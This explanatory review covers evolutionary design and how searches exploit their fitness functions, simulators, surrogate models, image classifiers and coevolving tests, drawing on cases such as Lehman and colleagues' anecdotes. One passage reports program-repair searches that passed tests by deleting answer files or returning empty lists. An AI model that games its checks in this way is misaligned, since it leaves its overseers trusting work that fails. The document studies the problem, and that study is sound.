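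A piston's shape, however, is fixed once it is built, like a wing's. In *Diesel Engine Combustion Chamber Geometry Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, Wickman, Senecal and Reitz (2001) let the search change the piston's bowl and crown as well as the injection settings, so it could reach designs that Senecal and Reitz's six inputs could not describe. Emissions and fuel consumption fell substantially in both engines they studied, but they optimised each engine at only one medium-speed, high-load condition. Drela's results are a reason to test such pistons at other speeds and loads before building them.

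### An antenna for a changed orbit

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a NASA mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms. Its engineers evolved one antenna, then had to evolve another because the orbit changed. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) gives both fitness functions.

The original orbit was highly elliptical and reached about 35,000 kilometres above the Earth. The main requirement was a gain of at least 0 decibels at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical. Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in a given direction compared with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions, and 0 decibels means the two are equal. The antenna also had to reflect little power back into the transmitter, weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres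 high and wide.

The algorithm evolved a short program for bending wire, with commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". Running the program built one arm, and three rotated copies completed the antenna. The score to minimise was

*F* = reflection × gain error × low-gain count

The low-gain count depended on how many sampled directions fell below the minimum gain. The reflection term put strong pressure on designs that missed the requirement, less on those that met it, and none on those that were comfortably better than required. This kept the search from pursuing further improvements in reflection that would not have helped the mission.

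When the terms are multiplied, a 10 per cent cut in any one of them improves the score equally. A product can also favour uneven designs even more than a sum does. The products for burner settings A, B and C are 9, 36 and 9, so B scores far worse than the other two.

The search produced an antenna that met the requirements. While it was in flight tests, a mission change put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels, about a third of the ideal antenna's signal power, at angles from 0 to 40 degrees. The existing antenna could not do this because its four identical arms cancelled the signal straight up.

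Every antenna with four identical arms has this gap, so no fitness function could have led the old search to a design without it. Besides changing the fitness function, the team switched to a single arm and ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to make precisely enough.

In the revised score, each angle had its own target and weight, and a smoothness term replaced the low-gain count. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, so an antenna with uneven gain around its axis would have given a fluctuating signal. For most angles, the gain penalty before weighting was

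- zero if the gain was at least 2 decibels;
- 2 − gain if the gain was between 0 and 2;
- 2 − 3 × gain if the gain was below 0.

In the higher frequency band, the penalty had a weight of 3 at 60 degrees and 0.4 at 20 degrees. A gain of −1 at 60 degrees would break the requirement and add 15 to the penalty. A gain of −4 at 20 degrees would meet the requirement but still add 5.6. The fitness function was thus stricter than the mission required, and it used low weights to give less importance to angles where the requirement was looser.

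| | First antenna | Second antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Required gain | At least 0 dB at 40–80° | The same, plus at least −5 dB at 0–40° |
| Shapes searched | Four identical arms, branches allowed | One arm, no branches |
| Third term in the score | Number of directions with low gain | Unevenness around the axis |
| Time reported | About 10 hours of computing | Less than a month, including changes to the software |
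| Outcome | Built and tested, then replaced | Launched on 22 March 2006 |

The 10-hour figure comes from a NASA statement published by SpaceNews. It covers only the initial computer search, so it is not comparable with the month for the second antenna. Hornby and colleagues estimate that an evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build.

A contractor had already spent about five months designing an antenna for ST5 by conventional methods, using four spiral wires. The satellite carries two antennas, and on a model of it, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38 per cent efficiency. One contractor antenna paired with one evolved antenna reached 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. The evolved design also needed no phasing circuit, so it had fewer parts to build.

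These are large differences, and tests in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that the second antenna met the requirements, so the simulated score was accurate enough to produce working hardware. But the comparison with the contractor involves only two antennas, and the teams chose different kinds, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the search method. Engineers selected the single bent wire before the algorithm ran. A hill-climber, or even random sampling, might have found a good design among such wires using the same simulator.

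The magazine Tech Briefs attributes the quick redesign to small changes, mostly in the fitness functions. That describes the work fairly, but the redesign could not have worked without the switch from four arms to one. Measuring the effect of the new fitness function would have required running the old one on the single-arm shapes as well. The team could also have tested how much evolution mattered by giving an engineer the new requirements, the simulator and the same month.

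## Reports of exploited scores and simulators

The engineering studies mostly describe successful searches. When a search exploits a flaw in its score, researchers usually fix the flaw, rerun the search and publish only the later result. Lehman and colleagues collected many of these unpublished episodes. Their collection also includes Ofria's account of organisms that passed a test by not replicating. Some episodes involved a simulator bug, while in others the software worked as written but the designer had left out a requirement that seemed too obvious to state.

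### Ninety submissions

Lehman and colleagues released the collection in 2018, revised it in 2019 and published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who run evolution on computers, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts are largely first-hand.

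The paper sorts the anecdotes into four categories: fitness functions that did not match what the experimenter wanted, bugs that the search exposed, valid solutions that exceeded the experimenter's expectations, and resemblances to biology. Most of the exploits are in the first two.

An account from the person who wrote the score, found the exploit and fixed it is good evidence that the exploit happened. But the collection can't show how common exploits are, because people with a story to tell were the most likely to reply, the organisers kept what they call the "greatest hits", and nobody counted the searches that ran without incident. The same 90 submissions could have come in whether one project in ten meets an exploit or one in a thousand.

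Published papers have the opposite bias, because by convention they report only the final successful experiments. Researchers also catch exploits most easily when the result looks absurd, so a subtly bad design may pass as a success. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common. That seems plausible given the variety of the cases, but measuring how common they are would take something like the survey of practitioners that Lehman and colleagues propose.

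### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted them to walk, crawl or otherwise move over land, and scored them on their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

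A uniform tower that topples about its base moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height. A 10-metre tower therefore averages half a metre a second over a 10-second trial without using any muscles, and a 20-metre tower averages twice that. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle with its muscles switched off before the measurement began, so that a tall creature was already lying on the ground.

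Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced static towers. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. If the centre of gravity starts halfway up, such a creature would score around 14.5 cm, while a motionless tower 50 cm tall would score 25 cm.

Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A static tower now got nothing, since its bottom block stayed on the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw them falling rather than jumping. Each had a few heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air.

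GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolution, scoring each altered program on how many tests it passes. In one evaluation, the program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

In another project, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were still broken. One had deleted the answer files, and the test gave every program full marks when the files were missing. Elsewhere, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain actions eventually produced working repairs in all these cases.

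### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Christian Gagné and others evolved a lens system that was twice as good as two families of designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary search had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. The specifications hadn't ruled this out, presumably because no optical designer would consider such a lens.

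William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the football-shaped buckyball. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked in reply why the physics model didn't handle that edge case.

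A toy formula shows how a model can be accurate in ordinary use and still allow this. Let *r* be the distance between two atoms, as a multiple of their normal spacing, and suppose that

energy = e^(12(1 − *r*)) − 2/*r*⁶

At the normal spacing, the energy is −1, and small changes raise it. At half the normal spacing it is about +275, so the atoms seem to repel each other strongly. At a tenth of the normal spacing it is about −1.95 million, and it keeps falling without limit as the atoms get closer. A search that moved the atoms in small steps from their normal positions would probably never cross the high-energy barrier in between, but a population scattered at random can start beyond it, and a large mutation can jump past it.

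The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. The search then found solutions with very low energies that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Marc Schoenauer described a similar outcome in a geophysical search that tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The search used a standard criterion for how well the waves align. The scores were excellent, but an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept the resulting chaotic piles of rock as a solution. Unlike the carbon model, this criterion had no reported error. Many arrangements of rock can apparently fit the same echoes, and geologists rule most of them out using knowledge that the score did not include.

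### A pattern in the test data

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn new skills without forgetting old ones. They presented each network with a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and rewarded or punished it for eating them. They changed which objects were poisonous every generation, so a network could not inherit the answer and had to learn it during its life.

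The high-scoring networks that evolved had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat after every poisonous item and abstain after every edible one without identifying anything.

This rule is always right when food and poison alternate, but only half the time when they come in random order with equal probability. The experimenters randomised the order, and the problem disappeared. They did not need to change the score, since it already rewarded correct choices.

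### Errors in simulated physics

Sims's swimming creatures exploited the way his simulator calculated motion. It first used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step. For a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)²

where Δ*t* is the length of the step and *ω* is 2π times the number of swings per second. The true factor is 1, as a perfect spring neither gains nor loses energy. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a weight that swings once every two seconds gains about 10 per cent in energy each second. One that swings five times a second gains a factor of about 12,000. The error is tolerable in slow movements and enormous in fast ones, and creatures evolved that twitched small body parts rapidly to swim at impossible speeds. Sims later used a method that estimates its own error and adapts the time step.

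His jumping creatures exploited an error in how the simulator handled collisions. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the simulator threw the creature into the air.

Nick Cheney and others had a related problem with simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that pushed them back out made the robots vibrate across the floor. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

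In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The solutions produced forces too large for the program to store, and these rolled over to zero. For example, a counter that holds values from 0 to 65,535 records a force of 60,000 correctly but records 65,536 as 0. A violent stop then scores better than a gentle one. Rejecting any run with an out-of-range number would remove this exploit. The experience also led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

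Games provide further examples:

| Task | What the search found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Getting robots past walls in the video game NERO | A wiggle that let them walk up the walls, because of a bug in the game engine | The developers closed the loophole, and the robots went around the walls |
| Winning at five-in-a-row on an infinite board | Moves so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed | The opponents forfeited many matches |
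| Scoring points in the Atari game Q\*bert | A way to finish the first level without advancing, after which points kept accumulating | The record rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million |

### Hardware that used its surroundings

Replacing a simulator with real hardware removes errors of this kind, but the hardware and the room have properties of their own. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It had to use 100 logic cells, with no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible because each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds.

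Thompson played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up its output voltage over each burst. If *iₜ* is the total for burst *t*, the score was

fitness = (1/10) × |*k*₁Σ*iₜ* − *k*₂Σ*iₜ*|

where the first sum covers the 1 kHz bursts and the second covers the 10 kHz bursts. The formula rewards any difference in average output between the two tones. With *k*₁ and *k*₂ equal, circuits that merely copied their input to their output scored slightly above zero, because of small errors in the measurement, and the search could not get past them. Thompson adjusted the constants, which differ by less than 1 per cent, until a copying circuit scored nothing.

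A circuit with no visible faults appeared after about 4,100 generations. Only 32 cells affected its behaviour, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these unconnected cells at a constant value severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that the cells interacted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that digital designers normally exclude.

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory and exploited peculiarities of one chip. Thompson's own measurements suggest that it depended less on both. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and at 43 °C or 23.5 °C its output was wrong a small fraction of the time. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population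 came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

He planned to score future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This resembles Drela's multi-point objective, with chips in place of flight conditions.

The radio described by Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), is a clearer exploit. Layzell wanted ten transistors to form an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal, at 25 kHz and without capacitors. For signals above 60 Hz the score was

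fitness = *a* + *k*(*f*min/*f*max)(*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, and *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds. At 60 Hz or below, the score was *a* alone.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell found that the formula had to reward a strong output, even if it was only noise, to get the search started. The 60 Hz limit prevented circuits from earning frequency points for the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

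Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably but amplified radio waves from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as the aerial. These signals were steady enough during each 2-millisecond test for the circuits to score well. Layzell had guarded against interference from the mains, but not from these radio waves.

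Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings. One stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on an electrical path through the oscilloscope that measured them, and failed when the oscilloscope was disconnected.

Bird and Layzell treat the radio mainly as an invention rather than a failure. They argue that evolution built a new kind of sensor, which a simulation could have produced only if the programmer had included radio waves. Constraining the circuits would make them easier to understand but would also rule out such inventions. A longer test or a shielded board would still be sensible for anyone who needs an oscillator.

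### Repairs that moved the exploit

Krcah's second score blocked the static tower, but it still measured the height of one body part, which can rise without the whole body leaving the ground. Measuring the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment would give the tower and the somersault almost nothing, since both always have a part on or near the ground. Sims used this measure for jumping, which left the simulator as the easiest thing to exploit, and his creatures got into the air through the collision error.

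The sorting program's test can be fixed in a finite number of repairs. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2. If the test checks only that the output is in order, an empty list passes. If it also requires a list of three numbers, the output 0, 0, 0 passes. If it requires the same numbers as the input, only 1, 2, 3 passes, because sorting means putting the same numbers in order. A program could still memorise the answers to a fixed set of inputs, but using new random inputs for each test would prevent that.

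Few goals can be defined so completely. No short list of conditions would have made every arrangement of atoms in the carbon model realistic, so excluding overlaps left other errors in place.

Fixing exploits can also seem useless even when it is making progress. Suppose a simulator contains five exploits. In each generation, the search has a 1 in 200 chance of finding each exploit and a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a genuine solution, and whichever it finds first takes over the population. An exploit then takes over in about 96 per cent of runs. Fixing one exploit reduces this to 95 per cent, fixing four reduces it to 83 per cent, and fixing all five reduces it to zero.

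The most effective repairs in these reports removed the condition that a whole group of exploits depended on. Letting Sims's creatures settle removed the energy that every kind of fall relied on, and randomising the order of food and poison made every rule based on the previous item useless. Ofria's first repair, which varied his test's inputs, was less effective because organisms could no longer recognise the test but could still pass it by chance.

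### Ordinary bugs or a general gap

These stories can be read as a list of software bugs. Feldt's overflow, the collision errors and the fault in NERO's game engine would all have been defects even if nobody had run an evolutionary algorithm. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-implementation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs, also reports deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. On this reading, better simulators would largely solve the problem, and the many searches that succeeded after a patch support that view.

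Lehman and colleagues argue that there is a more general problem, which is that experimenters often overestimate how well a number captures what they want. They compare the result to Goodhart's law. Several of their cases support this, because no program malfunctioned. The falling creatures obeyed the simulated physics and the thick lens met its specification, so better software would have produced the same results.

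Selection affected how much even a real bug mattered. The Euler method worked well for typical movements, and few people would have noticed its errors if designers had drawn the creatures by hand. Q\*bert's players and original developers had missed the scoring bug for decades, although the developers had worked on a different version of the game. Selection favours candidates whose scores overstate their quality, so exploits are possible in any field, but they are not inevitable. For example, the antennas for ST5 were evolved using a simulated score, and they worked when engineers built them.

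Whether a result is an exploit depends on the intended goal. Antoine Cully and others used MAP-Elites to find fast gaits for a six-legged robot, with a cell for each combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed the cell for no foot contact would stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among the valid solutions because the team wanted as many different gaits as possible. A team that needed the robot to carry a camera on its back would have called the same gait a failure and added another constraint.

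The practical advice is much the same whether these exploits are seen as bugs or as examples of a general problem. Lehman and colleagues recommend looking for ways a candidate could exploit the set-up and regularly watching what the evolved designs do. Someone who saw only the scores of Krcah's creatures would have thought they had become almost ten times better at jumping.

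## Scores given by learned models, opponents or attackers

Researchers who found an exploit in a hand-written score could usually trace it to a formula or a simulator and repair it. Exploits are harder to trace and repair when the score comes from a model fitted to data, from opponents that are also evolving, or from a test that somebody has tampered with. A search scored by a fitted model tends to converge on candidates that the model scores incorrectly, unless someone keeps checking them against the real measurement. Evolving opponents can find weaknesses that a fixed test misses, but a population can get better against its current opponents while getting worse against others. An attacker can put an error where the usual checks will not find it.

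### Why a search moves towards a surrogate's errors

Jin reports in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that a three-dimensional flow simulation can take more than ten hours. Engineers therefore often score most candidates with a surrogate model instead. To fit one, they simulate a sample of designs, choose a type of formula and adjust its coefficients to match the results as closely as possible. A quadratic, the most common polynomial choice, has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 coefficients for *n* design variables. Fitting it takes at least that many simulations, which is 6 for two variables, 91 for twelve and 861 for forty.

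Suppose a design's true cost is *x* + 1/*x*, where *x* ranges from 0.1 to 5. The best design is *x* = 1, with a cost of 2. An engineer has tested only *x* = 2, 3 and 4, and fits a quadratic through the three results.

| *x* | True cost | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.10 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 2.5 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3.5 | 3.79 | 3.78 |

Between the tested designs, the surrogate is accurate to within 0.01. But a search that minimises the predicted cost converges to *x* = 0.1, the worst design in the range. Selection discards designs whose cost the surrogate overestimates and keeps those whose cost it underestimates, and the largest errors usually lie far from the data.

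An error that is the same for every candidate does not harm a search that selects by rank. Jin and Rasheed (2005), in *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, therefore see the risk in inconsistent errors. They call a surrogate perfect for an evolution strategy if it selects the same candidates as the real fitness function would, even if its scores are wrong.

In the example, one real test helps a lot. If the engineer tests *x* = 0.1 and fits a cubic through all four results, the surrogate's minimum moves to *x* ≈ 2.02, where the true cost is 2.51.

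### False optima and real evaluations

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) tested an evolution strategy on two standard mathematical functions and found that it converged incorrectly when the surrogate had false optima, which are optima that the original fitness function does not have. Honda Research Institute Europe's patent on this method, *Approximate fitness functions*, gives detailed results.

One of the functions was the Ackley function, which has many local minima. The researchers trained a small neural network on 600 samples from a single evolutionary run, to imitate the data a company might have left over from an earlier project. The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and the search converged there. With the function's usual constants, the true value at that point is about 8.8, while the true minimum is 0, at the origin. On the second function, a network trained on 150 samples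 had its lowest point where the true value was very large.

Adding 150 random samples removed the false minima from both functions when they had two variables. With twelve variables, adding 450 random samples to 1,000 existing ones did not help, even though the networks fitted their training data well. In two dimensions, 150 points are enough for a grid with about 12 points per side, but in twelve dimensions a grid with only two points per side needs 4,096 points.

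The researchers then mixed real evaluations into the search. Each generation had 12 offspring, and the surrogate scored some of them while the real function scored the rest. On the twelve-variable Ackley function, averaged over 10 runs:

- If the algorithm chose the offspring for real evaluation at random, it needed at least 9 of the 12 to converge correctly.
- If it chose those with the best predicted scores, it needed about half, according to Jin and Rasheed.
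- If it also retrained the network on the new results, 2 of the 12 were enough for the best score it reported to be correct, but finding a good solution still took about half.

On the other function, 6 of the 12 were enough, or 5 with retraining. Choosing the offspring with the best predicted scores probably works better because they are about to become parents, so a real test can correct a wrong score before it affects the next generation.

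These savings are small for a method meant to avoid real evaluations, since a search that still needs half of them can at best halve its computing time. Honda Research Institute Europe proposes adjusting the share of real evaluations during the run, raising it when the surrogate's recent errors are large. Another option is to use the surrogate to guide crossover and mutation but select by the real score. Jin reports that researchers consider this less likely to mislead the search, because even a poor surrogate should usually do better than random variation, but it may save few evaluations.

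Some surrogates also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. Designers use these estimates either to reject candidates whose predictions are too uncertain, which makes the search more cautious, or to give uncertain candidates a bonus, so that the search explores designs far from the data. The bonus makes sense only if the chosen candidates then get a real test, since otherwise it rewards them just for having uncertain predictions.

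### Learned models of aerofoils and cars

More recent surrogates are larger, but optimisers still exploit them. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) used a learned aerofoil model that outputs a confidence value with each prediction, and normally restricted the optimiser to designs with high-confidence predictions. When this constraint was removed in a short-landing task, the optimiser exploited the model, and the model's confidence fell to nearly zero.

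Strict constraints can also exclude good designs. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compared four surrogates for the lift-to-drag ratio and checked their predictions by simulation. One surrogate collapsed during the optimisation. Adding strict constraints prevented the collapse but seemed to keep the optimiser from reaching better designs that it found with another surrogate. The study compares ways of training surrogates, but its simulations ignored air friction, so it does not establish that the final aerofoils would fly well.

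The alternative is to run the real simulation when the surrogate's prediction is uncertain. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) did this for car bodies. For a sport utility vehicle, the extra simulations reduced the gap between predicted and simulated drag from 2.78 to 1.25 per cent. They also increased the drag reduction confirmed by simulation from 4.36 to 7.96 per cent.

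Optimisers do not always exploit errors in the learned model that scores their designs. *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic design methods, used an established flow program to recheck the best aerofoils from the top four methods on a multi-point drag problem. The learned surrogate's scores had errors of no more than 0.50 per cent, and the program ranked the methods in the same order. This result covers only one well-tested surrogate on one problem, and *ShapeBench* also discusses exploitation of the same surrogate's confidence in a single-point task.

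### Images that a classifier accepts and people do not

A classifier is a model trained to sort inputs into categories, and it usually gives a confidence for each one. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used that confidence as a fitness function for evolving images. They used one network trained on handwritten digits and another trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. MAP-Elites kept the highest-scoring image it found for each category. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures.

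They tried two encodings. The direct one stored each pixel's value separately and started from random noise. The indirect one evolved small pattern-generating networks like those on Picbreeder, which tend to produce symmetric, repetitive images.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Either | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
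| Photographs | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images looked nothing like digits, and most of the others looked like static or abstract patterns. Even with the direct encoding, the search found images that the network assigned to 45 photograph categories with at least 99 per cent confidence.

The last two rows use the same fitness function, so the difference in how far the search could exploit it came from the encoding. The encoding does not explain why the images were unrecognisable, because Picbreeder's visitors had evolved recognisable pictures with the same kind of network. The ImageNet classifier often gave those pictures labels related to the ones the visitors had chosen. The main difference was that people selected the Picbreeder pictures, while the unrecognisable images were selected by the classifier's score.

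Many of the images contained something typical of their category. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange shapes on blue. Removing some copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the model's confidence slightly, so repetition had raised the score.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the cause is what such classifiers learn, which is how to tell categories apart rather than what typical members look like. Suppose a classifier reduces an image to one number *z*, for how much starfish-like texture it contains, and reports a confidence of

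1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If real photographs of starfish have a *z* of about 3, they get 95 per cent confidence. An image with a *z* of 10, far outside the range of any photograph, gets 99.995 per cent. A search for the highest confidence therefore moves towards images unlike any photograph, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) later proved that a very common class of networks gives arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

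Following the slope of the classifier's confidence, as Drela's optimiser did with drag, also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence, so evolution was not essential to the result.

### Retraining the classifier on its mistakes

Adding a category for fooling images and retraining the network did not help on the digits. After 15 rounds of evolving images and retraining on them, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that scored 99.99 per cent.

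On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. However, the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the images' encoding. When Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it classified 45 of them as fooling images. The lower confidence therefore does not necessarily mean that the network had become better at recognising objects such as starfish.

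Using several classifiers also gave limited protection. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs, and after 4,000 generations evolution had found images that scored at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 categories. Networks trained on the same photographs share some of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*SPOOF* (2025) repeated both evolutionary attacks on modern networks and still found fooling images that the networks classified with high confidence. ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, was the most susceptible. Retraining gave only partial resistance, because a new attack still succeeded with slightly more attempts. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger and Kun, 2023) tested a model that links pictures with text, and found single images that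 the model matched to many different descriptions, although people saw no connection.

A learned aerofoil model and an image classifier fail in similar ways, but the aerofoil model is easier to check because a simulator can retest a wing overnight. Checking the classifier means asking a person whether an image looks like a starfish. Jin notes that people who judge candidates for an evolutionary search soon get tired, which is one reason for replacing them with a model.

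### Tests that evolve

In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve together and each determines the other's scores. W. Daniel Hillis gave the classic demonstration in 1990 with sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers on two wires if they are out of order. The aim is to sort every input with as few comparisons as possible.

A four-wire network that compares wires 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4 sorts 12 of the 16 possible inputs made of 0s and 1s. Only these 16 need checking, because a network that sorts all of them sorts every other input too. It fails on the four that have exactly one 1 in each half, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, which it leaves unchanged. Comparing wires 2 and 3 at the end would fix all four.

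The faulty network is right on 75 per cent of random inputs. If an experimenter picks five different inputs at random as a fixed test, the network has an 18 per cent chance of a perfect score, because the test may include none of the four inputs it fails on.

Suppose the tests also evolve, and each test is scored by how many networks it defeats. The four inputs that defeat the faulty network spread through the population of tests, and the network's score falls towards zero. A network that includes the missing comparison then has a large advantage. Once such networks take over, those four inputs score zero, and selection favours tests that defeat the new networks.

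Hillis evolved sorting networks for 16 wires. His best network used 65 comparisons when the tests did not evolve and 61 when they did, one more than the best network then known. Evolving the tests plausibly helped because random tests rarely expose the faults in a nearly correct network. Sorting is also an unusually safe problem for this method because anyone can check the final network on all 65,536 inputs of 0s and 1s, whereas most games have no such check.

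### Cycling, lost gradients and forgetting

Success against current opponents may not mean progress. Populations playing rock, paper, scissors can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, like the bacteria that gain and lose their poison and antidote. Each change raises a population's score, but no population gets better at the game. Elitism does not help, because which player is best depends on the opponents.

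The scores can also become useless when one side gets too far ahead. If every candidate loses every game, they all score zero, and selection among them is random. Researchers call this loss of gradient.

A population can forget a useful skill when that skill stops improving scores. Suppose players have learned to defend against an early attack, and opponents therefore stop attacking early. Mutations that damage the defence no longer lower a player's score, so the population can lose the defence, and the early attack then works again.

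One remedy is to keep past champions as opponents, so that a candidate must still beat strategies that have died out. Another is competitive fitness sharing, in which each opponent is worth one point, divided equally among the candidates that beat it. Suppose nine candidates beat opponents 1, 2 and 3, and a tenth beats only opponent 4. If fitness is the number of wins, the nine score 3 each and the tenth scores 1. With fitness sharing, the nine score 0.33 each and the tenth still scores 1, so selection preserves the only candidate that can beat opponent 4.

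Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew studied many of these problems in 1997 and proposed competitive fitness sharing as a remedy. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies related ideas to game strategies written by language models.

### Evolving opponents for capture the flag

Their game was a simulated naval version of capture the flag, with three vessels on each side. Each candidate was a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines, and a language model rewrote successful programs to make new ones. The search started from four hand-written strategies and added three mechanisms to the usual loop:

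- Each new champion joined the pool of opponents that later candidates had to face.
- The opponent that the champion found hardest got double weight in the score.
- Candidates that looked good after 3 games against each opponent had to play 20 before the algorithm accepted them as champions.

The longer test mattered because results from 3 games were a very poor measure of strength. In early trials, the correlation between rankings from 3 games and rankings from 20 to 40 games was only 0.11. Chance explains much of this. If one strategy wins 60 per cent of its games against an opponent and another wins 50 per cent, the better one gets more wins only 44 per cent of the time when each plays 3 games, and about 68 per cent of the time when each plays 20.

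The opponents' weights sum to 100 per cent, so doubling one lowers the others. If five opponents start at 20 per cent each, doubling the weight of the hardest raises it to 40 per cent and lowers the rest to 15 per cent each. If the same opponent were hardest again, it would account for 80 per cent of the score, and the search could then produce a specialist against that opponent.

The researchers compared their method, FAMOU, with two other systems in which a language model evolves programs. Each system ran three times for 400 rounds with the same model and starting strategies. The final test used the five original opponents and five others that no search had used for selection.

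| System | Win rate, familiar opponents | Win rate, new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the opponents used in the search, but its win rate fell by more than half against new ones. A designer who checked only the search opponents would therefore have picked the wrong system. A FAMOU strategy also came first in the hardware round and third in simulation at a 2026 competition, where other teams supplied the opponents.

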